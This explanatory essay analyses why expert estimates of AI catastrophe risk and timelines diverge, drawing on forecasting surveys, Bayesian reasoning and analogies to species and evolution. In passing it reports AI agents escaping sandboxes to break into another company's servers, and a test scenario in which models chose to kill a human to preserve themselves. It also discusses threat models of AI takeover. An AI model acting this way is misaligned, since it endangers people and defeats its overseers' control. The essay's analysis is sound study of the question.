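# How worldviews and metaphors shape disagreement over AI risk estimates

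## How far estimates of AI risk differ, and what could explain it

People who study artificial intelligence often express the danger they see in it as p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They also give timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Both estimates vary greatly from person to person. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) collected well-known p(doom) values ranging from just "above 0%" for Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

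Estimates may differ this widely because people define doom differently, know different things about AI, care about different things, or trust different people. They may also start from different pictures of what AI is, such as a new species, the product of a process like evolution, a tool, or a market. How much each factor contributes is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because these factors tend to occur together in the same people.

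### The range of estimates

One of the most alarming recent statements came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and that a president would have no more success stopping them than a private citizen would have stopping the US military. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the coming year at about 10%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking for himself and not for the board.

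Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini (2026) this in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, without giving a number. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the narrower claim that AI will not cause human extinction by 2030, while granting that it already does harm and carries many real risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives low numerical estimates, presenting the median answer from a standing panel of AI experts alongside forecasts by leading AI models.

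| Who | Probability | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, quoted by Wells | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | development continues as fast as possible |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none stated |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Marcus | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
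| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports | 25% | human extinction | "next few decades" | none stated |
| Four AI models, median, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 6% | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | none |
| Expert panel, median, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | much the same catastrophe | 2050 | none |

Timelines look decades apart too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050.

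These are different milestones, though. The AGI question was about a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. A company could replace its researchers well before that. The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If both medians are treated as one person's answers and the other 20% is included, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves to the late 2050s.

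### Different questions behind the same number

Some of the outcomes in the table overlap without one containing the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about a tenth of humanity but leaves recovery possible, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential risks include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a takeover in which nobody died would be existential, but it would not count under the expert panel's question. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would count, though it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

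The deadline attached to an estimate can easily change when someone repeats it. Hubinger wrote his post in reply to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, who had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger said Coxon was correct and gave his own figure for "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Many of the figures in circulation, including those in Shendruk's list, have no deadline.

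The conditions a forecaster assumes matter as much. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Christiano's even odds assume that AI development continues at full speed, and he hopes the real risk is lower because he hopes governments will slow it down. A forecaster who expects strong government action could agree with him entirely about the technology and still give a much lower estimate.

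So the estimates differ partly because they answer different questions, but matching the questions does not always narrow the spread. Hubinger gives more than 10% to the death of all humans by 2036 and so, to be consistent, must give more than 10% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median expert gives that milder event 2%, at most a fifth of Hubinger's figure. Some other pairs of estimates that look close may also differ this much on a matched question. Even the four AI models, which all answered the same question with the same definition, gave estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

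### What a single probability leaves out

Two people can also answer the same question with the same number and mean different things by it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance and only in small part randomness. When someone rolls a die, randomness means not knowing which face will come up, while ignorance means not knowing what is on the faces.

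Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a confidence of one in six that a star will come up, because you know of only one star. The plausibility of a star is four in six, because only two sides definitely lack one. If someone asks for a probability, you might extrapolate from the sides you have seen and say one in three.

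Lohn takes the terms for the first two answers, Belief and Plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. An expert divides a total of 1 into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C. Plausibility is 1 − N, the share that counter-evidence has not ruled out. Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). A p(doom) of 0.25 could come from C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 with no ignorance, or from C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 with ignorance of 0.996. The first expert thinks catastrophe is mostly implausible, while the second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing.

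Lohn applies this to the skeptics and the concerned, two groups in a 2023 study whose estimates the brief gives as 0.001 and 0.25. (The brief calls the 0.25 a probability of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction in another, so even critics of p(doom) can blur the two outcomes.) Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, in which case the skeptics would need N = 0.4995 and the concerned N = 0.0015. Their probabilities would then differ 250-fold even though they agreed on the strength of the case for catastrophe, because they would disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows.

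That is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked either group for the extra numbers. It also depends heavily on the conversion rule, which leaves ignorance out. Someone who split the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 0.25 for the skeptics and 0.50 for the concerned from the same evidence, and the 250-fold gap would shrink to twofold. Under the even-split rule, a person who says 0.001 has to claim near-complete knowledge. Whether real skeptics would claim that is worth finding out, and Lohn proposes also asking people how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

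Lohn concedes that the answers would be no easier to check than p(doom) itself. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that the usual way to test a forecaster, setting a deadline and waiting, works poorly when the forecast is that everyone dies. He also reports that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", which fits Lohn's distinction well.

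### Framings, worldviews and other terms

A *framing* is a person's idea of what kind of thing AI is, and it determines what they compare AI with and which questions seem important to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He saw the incident as an engineering fault in a tool. Someone who sees AI as a new kind of creature would be more likely to call it an escape.

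A *worldview* is broader and need not mention AI. The belief that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which Lohn reports among the skeptics, applies equally to railways and fusion power.

A *metaphor* describes one thing in terms of another and need not come with an argument that the two are alike. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, used one when he said of AI models, "These things are alien," in a passage that Grey and Segerie reprint. An *analogy* draws an explicit inference, such as that AI may drive humans to extinction because it may become more intelligent than they are, and more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. According to Lohn, the precedent of these extinctions swayed the concerned group.

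A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. One example is whether smaller AI disasters would push governments to pass protective laws before a very large one could happen. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expect this, so evidence that they are wrong should raise their estimates.

A *superforecaster* is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, for instance about elections and wars, on questions that resolve within about two years. That accuracy may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

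### Rival explanations and what each predicts

If *definitions* are the main cause, most of the spread should vanish when everyone answers the same precisely worded question. Each person's estimate should also change substantially when the wording changes from extinction to takeover, or from 2030 to 2100. The gap between Hubinger and the median expert on a matched question suggests that definitions aren't the complete explanation, though comparing one person with a median provides only weak evidence.

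If estimates differ because people have different *information*, they should converge once people pool what they know, and new evidence should move everyone's estimates in the same direction. Timeline forecasts sometimes do this. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Before that estimate, the member of Lifland and colleagues' group with the shortest timeline gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards every member thought 2027 likely. But they already shared a way of interpreting such evidence, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether LeCun would have changed his forecast. People may also know about different parts of the problem. Marcus, for example, accepts that staff at AI companies have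 technical expertise but doubts that they know much about how wars work.

If *framings or worldviews* instead explain most of the disagreement, people should still disagree after agreeing on a definition and reading the same documents, because they would interpret the documents differently. They should agree more about next year than about the rest of the century, for which data are scarce and the choice of comparison matters more. Their beliefs about subjects that have little to do with AI should also predict their p(doom). Lohn reports, for example, that the concerned were more willing than the skeptics to give weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. And if metaphors have an independent effect, an experiment that changes only the metaphor in a text should shift readers' estimates.

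*Values* affect estimates less directly, since a probability is not a preference. Christiano regards a takeover as terrible even if nobody dies, because it would end human self-determination. A person content to live under benevolent machines could agree with him about the odds of every event and still report a lower p(doom). If values are the main cause of disagreement, people should agree on how likely plainly described events are, but disagree about which ones count as doom or how much to give up to avoid them. Some people may also adjust the number they report to suit a purpose. Harford lists attention and reputation among the reasons people make forecasts, and Coxon alleged that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If people adjust their estimates this way, their public and confidential answers should differ.

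The last possible explanation is *trust*. Few people can check every step of the technical argument, so most rely on someone else for part of it. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI risk. Shendruk argues that an expert's p(doom) rests on reputation, not data. If trust is the main cause, estimates should cluster by employer and social circle, and the same argument should persuade people more when it comes from an ally. Clustering alone would not show that trust is the cause, because people who already fear AI may seek jobs in AI safety, and colleagues share information and framings as well as loyalties. To separate trust from framing, a researcher would have to present the same argument from different speakers, then different descriptions of AI from the same speaker.

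## How a framing could change a probability

Someone who thinks of AI as a new species still has to make several choices to arrive at a probability: which past cases to count, what to expect by default, how much weight to give each new event, and which side must prove its case. A framing can influence all of these choices, and some of them can change the probability more than tenfold without anyone making a reasoning error.

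### Which past cases to count

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. An insurer can estimate how likely a 60-year-old driver is to crash this year from the share of 60-year-old drivers who crashed last year. But the same driver also belongs to other classes, such as van drivers, Leeds residents and people who have never had an accident, and each class has its own crash rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point, because a class of drivers exactly like this one would contain no other drivers to count.

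Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. This helps insurers but doesn't help much with AI, because humanity's first encounter with machines more capable than itself is an individual case.

The skeptics and the concerned, the two groups in Lohn's example, spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists some of the reference classes that came up. These include the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, and earlier fears about technology such as Y2K, the date bug that people expected to cripple computers in 2000. Y2K is a natural comparison if you see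 AI as a technology, and the extinctions are a natural comparison if you see it as a species.

Hypothetical counts show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose one person lists 98 technologies that people once feared and finds that none destroyed humanity. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an outcome that occurred k times in n cases as (k + 1) / (n + 2), which keeps the estimate above zero even if the outcome has never occurred. Here it gives 1/100, or 1%. Another person lists 98 species that met a more capable newcomer and finds that 24 died out. The same rule gives 25/100, or 25%.

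The zero in the first list is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have survived to record a technology that killed everyone. The result from the second list depends heavily on which species it includes, since rats and crows have done much better around humans than mammoths did.

Neither person has to rely on a single class, though. Someone who is 90% sure the technology list is the right one, and gives the species list the other 10%, should estimate 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25% = 3.4%. Someone with the reverse weights should estimate 22.6%. A 10% doubt about the class more than triples the low estimate but takes only about a tenth off the high one, so people with very low estimates need to be very sure that the alarming comparisons don't apply. One of the concerned participants similarly argued that conflicting reference classes should cast doubt on extremely confident starting points.

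Others in the concerned group thought AI would change the world too radically for base rates to be much use. They then had to estimate the risk from arguments about AI itself, and their estimates depended on what they took to be the default.

### What happens by default

A participant identified as Teshi in Rosenberg and colleagues' report named two ways of reasoning. A forecaster using *default-success* lists the things that must all happen for humans to go extinct and multiplies their probabilities. A forecaster using *default-failure* does the same with the things that must all happen for humans to survive. Teshi thought skeptics tended to use default-success, while many of the concerned, including Teshi, used default-failure.

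Suppose the future depends on four questions: whether developers can control what AI systems aim for, whether companies take enough care, whether governments cooperate, and whether society can defend itself against an AI system that goes wrong. Suppose also that each answer has a 50% chance of being no, and that the answers are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

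Suppose four factors each have an independent 50% chance of going well. In a default-success calculation, disaster requires all four to go badly, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Humanity is like a plane that can fly on any one of its four engines. In a default-failure calculation, survival requires all four to go well, so the probability of survival is 6.25% and that of disaster is 93.75%. Here humanity is like a chain with four links, which breaks if any link does.

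The same four questions can't have both structures at once. They have 16 possible combinations of answers. In one combination everything goes badly and in another everything goes well, and both kinds of forecaster agree about those. They disagree about the 14 mixed combinations, which have a total probability of 87.5%, exactly the gap between their estimates. Default-success counts every mixed combination as survival, and default-failure counts every one as disaster. There are also positions in between:

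| Disaster happens if | Combinations out of 16 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| at least one question goes badly | 15 | 93.75% |
| at least two go badly | 11 | 68.75% |
| at least three go badly | 5 | 31.25% |
| all four go badly | 1 | 6.25% |

This makes the argument easier to work through than it first appears. Two people with estimates of 6.25% and 93.75% may agree on all four questions. They need to discuss the mixed cases, such as what would happen if developers failed to control their systems but governments cooperated well. Each person's answer may vary from case to case, since some safeguards could matter much more than others.

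The number of steps also affects the estimate. Someone who splits each question into two parts that must both go badly, and gives every part 50%, will put the probability of disaster at 0.4% instead of 6.25%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep the original answer, they would have to give each part about 71%. Making the same mistake with the requirements for survival raises the probability of disaster to 99.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups appealed to the principle that long chains of specific outcomes are unlikely. The principle is true, but it favours whichever side describes the other side's outcome as a long chain.

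Independence is also a strong assumption. A race between AI companies, for example, could make careless companies, poorly controlled systems and uncooperative governments all more likely. Suppose each question after the first has an 80% chance of going the same way as the one before it. The probability that all four go badly is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%, and the probability that all four go well is the same. Default-success gives a 25.6% chance of disaster and default-failure gives 74.4%. If the four questions always went the same way, both calculations would give 50% and the choice of default wouldn't matter.

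Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. If early failures frighten people into acting, a bad answer to one question makes a good answer to the next more likely. If each question has an 80% chance of going the opposite way from the one before, all four go badly only 0.4% of the time. But all four also go well only 0.4% of the time, so the probability of disaster under default-failure rises to 99.6%. The 99.6% figure assumes that success makes people complacent as reliably as failure makes them careful, which seems doubtful.

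Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answers to their forecasting questions to depend on one another, but they did not measure how strongly. Without that information, multiplying probabilities together can give a badly wrong answer even if each one is right.

### How much a new event counts

Bayes' rule tells people how to change a probability when they learn something new. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, and one of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

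odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Take the two people who started at 1% and 25%, and suppose they see something that is five times likelier if the danger is real. The first person's odds go from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, which is a probability of about 4.8%. The second person's go from 1 to 3 to 5 to 3, which is 62.5%. If more evidence of the same strength comes in, and each piece is independent of the others, their estimates change like this:

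| Pieces of evidence | Starting at 1% | Starting at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 25.0% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 62.5% | 57.7 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 89.3% | 69.1 |
| 3 | 55.8% | 97.7% | 41.9 |
| 4 | 86.3% | 99.5% | 13.2 |

After one piece of evidence the gap has more than doubled, although both people reasoned correctly and agreed about how strong the evidence was. The second person's odds are still 33 times the first person's, as they are in every row, but an onlooker might decide that one of them was being stubborn. The gap in percentage points starts to shrink only at the third piece, when the higher estimate has almost no room left to rise. Reassuring evidence would shrink the gap at once. Evidence that is five times likelier if the danger is *not* real, for example, would take the two people to 0.2% and 6.25%.

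All of this assumes they agree on the likelihood ratio, and people with different framings may not. LeCun attributed the break-in at Hugging Face to leaky sandboxes. If badly designed sandboxes let agents out whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, the break-in is equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and someone who starts at 1% should stay at 1%. Someone who sees the same break-in as an early loss of control might use a ratio of 5 and go from 25% to 62.5%.

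Some of the 2023 participants used a likelihood ratio of 1. One question was whether a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030. A skeptic called Flint would have kept an estimate of 1.1% either way. Yael, from the concerned group, would have gone from 17.5% to 21% if such a robot appeared, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, and down to about 15.8% if it didn't.

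Yael's numbers also meet a requirement of Bayes' rule. If an event would raise your estimate, its absence has to lower it, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is, has to equal your present estimate. Yael gave the robot a 33% chance, and 0.33 × 21% + 0.67 × 15.8% is about 17.5%. Someone who would treat a break-in as proof of danger, and years without one as proof that AI was waiting to act, violates this requirement. So does someone who would dismiss every break-in as a bug but take a quiet year as evidence of safety.

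Flint's ratio of 1 isn't necessarily an evasion, since skilled robots could be equally likely in futures that end well and in futures that end badly. But if a person's framing gives every possible event a ratio of 1, nothing that happens can change their estimate of the risk.

People can also disagree about whether the same evidence raises or lowers the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean for AI risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070. Ten participants thought the risk would be higher, eight lower and four the same. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

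Some of these disagreements may be less real than they look, because people asked about a hypothetical event may imagine different versions of it. The report's example is an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who already fears AI may picture a system fighting off powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a trivial case that only technically counts. They would then report different changes to their risk estimates, even if they would react identically to the same real incident.

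### Who has to prove what

The skeptics and the concerned agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had already lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

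Bayes' rule gives the slogan a more exact meaning. To reach even odds, a person who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not, while a person who starts at 25% needs evidence that is only three times likelier. The burden of proof in this sense is the starting probability in another form. People can easily count it twice, by starting at 1% because catastrophes are rare and then marking down each piece of evidence for the same reason.

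Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a risk of extinction of about 0.05% for the next century. The record is a decent guide to the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but none of those centuries contained advanced AI. Applying it to AI assumes that AI is another hazard of the kind humanity has already lived through, and people with different framings disagree about whether it is.

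Burden of proof has another meaning, which concerns what people should do rather than what they should believe. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit, without having to believe that the defendant is certainly innocent. Similarly, a government could require AI companies to prove that their systems are safe without thinking that most of them are dangerous. People mix up the two meanings when they go from "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" to a probability near zero, or from "nobody has proved that AI is safe" to one near 100%. Both treat missing evidence as evidence for one side. Lohn's proposal to record ignorance separately would make this mistake easier to see.

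### When an analogy is good evidence

Anyone who picks a reference class for AI has judged that AI is relevantly like the cases in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses *source* for the familiar case in an analogy and *target* for the case someone wants to draw a conclusion about. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid took the Earth as his source and the other planets as his target. He argued that it was reasonable to think they might have inhabitants because they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons.

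Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy because some similarities are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties among swans as "is the same length as" has among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should therefore expect lines of the same length to do so.

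The psychologist Dedre Gentner offered a better account in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which argued that a good analogy carries over relations between things, not their individual features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, even though their shapes differ. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the Sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter. Mass, unlike heat, belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and orbits, in which changing one thing changes the others. Gentner's encyclopedia entry, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), still defines analogy by a shared system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

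By this standard, it is a weak objection to say that AI can't be compared with a species because it has no body or doesn't breed, unless bodies or breeding help explain the outcome that the comparison predicts. But a lot of shared structure isn't enough to make an analogy sound. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there could be simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is also frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

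The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents, starts evaluating an analogy by asking what connects the known features to the predicted one. That connection must be clear in the source, and no known difference may break it in the target. If the claim is that AI may drive humans to extinction as humans did other species, its defender has to say what connected human intelligence with those extinctions, and its critic has to find a link in that connection that AI lacks. They would then be arguing about causes, which is more useful than exchanging lists of similarities.

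The connection between the shared properties and the predicted one doesn't always have to be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He had no causal theory linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but he could test the prediction, and he called for an experiment.

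Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks that the strength of each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. The encyclopedia entry's objection is that Norton's view gives little guidance when nobody knows whether the two things being compared work the same way, which is the situation with AI.

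Even a good analogy may not justify a specific probability. Often it shows only that an idea is plausible enough to investigate, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of plausibility is hard to translate into a probability. The philosopher Susan Stebbing, for example, found Reid's argument for life on other planets suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about those planets. An analogy with extinct species could likewise justify studying AI takeover without justifying a 25% estimate of its probability.

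### Framing as a summary of past evidence

A framing can contain a great deal of evidence, so it is partly a false choice to say that framing rather than evidence drives estimates of AI risk. The facts behind an analogy are usually already known, so they can't count as new evidence in Bayes' rule. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies instead help set the starting probability, by showing that a hypothesis deserves a serious one. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly because most technologies did is summarising a long history. Someone who fears AI because humans helped drive the mammoths to extinction is also drawing on history, but the two disagree about which part of the past is relevant.

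A framing can come from a film or a friend and contain almost no evidence. It can also influence what evidence people look for. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory later provided an entirely different explanation. If researchers who see AI as a tool mostly study misuse, and those who see it as a species mostly test for power-seeking, each group will find more of what it expected and can say it is following the evidence.

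### Four tests of whether framing drives estimates

To find out how much framing really matters, researchers can check four things:

1. **Changing the framing changes the number.** The difficult part of such an experiment is keeping the facts the same. A text that mentions mammoths gives readers a past case as well as a metaphor, and a reader who hadn't thought of that case may be right to change an estimate.

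2. **Disagreement survives shared evidence.** Researchers should measure this in odds, because the gap in percentage points can grow even when everyone agrees about the evidence. If one person's odds stay 33 times another's, they are reading the evidence alike and differ only in where they started. If the ratio changes, they are reading it differently. Either result could come from framing, but also from things that one of them knew beforehand and never shared.

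3. **The same outlook shows on other subjects.** A person who uses default-success for AI should tend to use it for nuclear war and pandemics too. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether their two groups would differ about long theoretical arguments in other debates. If they did, the cause might be a broad worldview and not a picture of AI in particular, and professional training or personality could explain the pattern as well.

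4. **The framing predicts how people read new events.** Researchers would have to ask people what they compare AI with, and how much a precisely described event would change their estimate, before it happens. The question about economic growth suggests that this test could be hard to pass. Five of the concerned thought that very fast growth would mean more risk and six thought it would mean less, so knowing that someone belonged to that group would have been almost no help in predicting the answer.

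## AI as a new species, and the comparison with evolution

Two comparisons with biology recur in arguments that AI is dangerous. Some people compare advanced AI with a more capable species arriving among humans, and fear that humans will lose out, as many animals did when humans arrived. Others compare AI training with natural selection, which produced humans who care about much besides reproduction, and fear that training will likewise produce AI systems with many goals their developers didn't intend.

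People often confuse the comparison of AI to a new species with the comparison to evolution. The first is about what happens to humans if something more capable wants different things than they do, and the second is about why it would want different things.

### Gorillas, mammoths and humans

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the species comparison the gorilla problem. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, it starts from the split between the ancestors of gorillas and humans about ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose. Russell asks why humans should expect to do better than gorillas if they build something more intelligent than themselves.

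Other people point to mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large mammals, many of which died out in the thousands of years after humans reached their continents. Scientists still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. Gorillas, by contrast, survive in the places humans leave to them, so someone persuaded by the gorilla comparison could give a high probability to AI takeover and a much lower one to human extinction.

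The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the "second species" argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, thought it plausible, and by the report's conclusion he had turned it into four premises:

1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than humans.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large, long-term goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
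4. Such systems would end up in control of humanity's future.

None of these mentions a species. The animal precedents mainly support the fourth, and only partly, because most animal species have survived the arrival of humans. Large animals declined partly because they breed slowly, so hunters could kill them faster than they were born. Other animals lost land that humans wanted. Intelligence made humans able to do this harm, but which animals suffered depended on what humans wanted.

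Bartha's standard for analogies therefore requires a defender of the comparison to say which goals of AI systems would conflict with human survival. In Russell's version, the conflict arises if the systems pursue an objective that leaves out human welfare, even if they aren't hostile, just as a builder who drains a marsh can kill the frogs without having anything against them.

The extinctions also usually took many generations. The mammoths died out anyway, but people, unlike mammoths, could use that time to study AI and pass laws about it. Africa lost fewer of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did, and one common explanation is that African animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors while human hunting was still improving. If so, a gradual arrival is safer than a sudden one.

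Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They expect AI to arrive gradually, passing through a middle range between powerless and all-powerful where people can notice problems and correct them. Their example of something in that range is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world.

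Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reply that even if progress is gradual, whatever keeps weak AI safe must also work, the first time, on AI strong enough to defeat humanity. They compare this to enslaving young dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they matured. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody can learn anything from dragons because they don't exist. Mammoths are also of little help in judging whether good behaviour in a weaker AI system is evidence about a stronger one, because no extinct animal faced an opponent it had built and tested.

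### Instincts and objectives

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, disputes the second and third premises. It argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that intelligent aliens might well share the human hunger for power, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces cooperation and altruism only under particular conditions. AI has a different origin, but selection comes in degrees. A shorter version of the paper uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme for ranking cases by features such as how faithfully things copy themselves. Computer viruses are a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but often don't mutate. AI models that people copy for their usefulness and obedience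 are far from wild animals on this scale, but models that copied themselves without permission and competed for computers would be much closer.

Russell accepts that machines have no objectives of their own, writing in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, part of which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, that people give them their objectives. He worries, as he explained in the journal *Daedalus*, that those objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly. Even without an instinct, an agent with a badly chosen long-term objective would have practical reasons to stay switched on and to acquire money and computing power, since these help with almost any objective.

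Some evidence suggests that self-preservation doesn't require an evolutionary past. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues respond that this kind of behaviour is human, not alien. Their response hardly supports LeCun's position, though, because the models learned from text by people who did evolve, and may have picked up evolved habits from it. Still, an invented scenario is limited evidence of what a model would do in a real one.

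LeCun has also argued that a takeover is unlikely because it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He wrote this in a half-serious 2016 post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces, and compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. This is default-success reasoning, and it assumes that engineers know how to build the equivalent safeguards into AI.

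Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a comparison with cars to make nearly the opposite point. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Clark imagined Ford talking about its products the way AI companies do and no carmaker does. In his example, Ford announces that it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds, and calls this a long-term research challenge.

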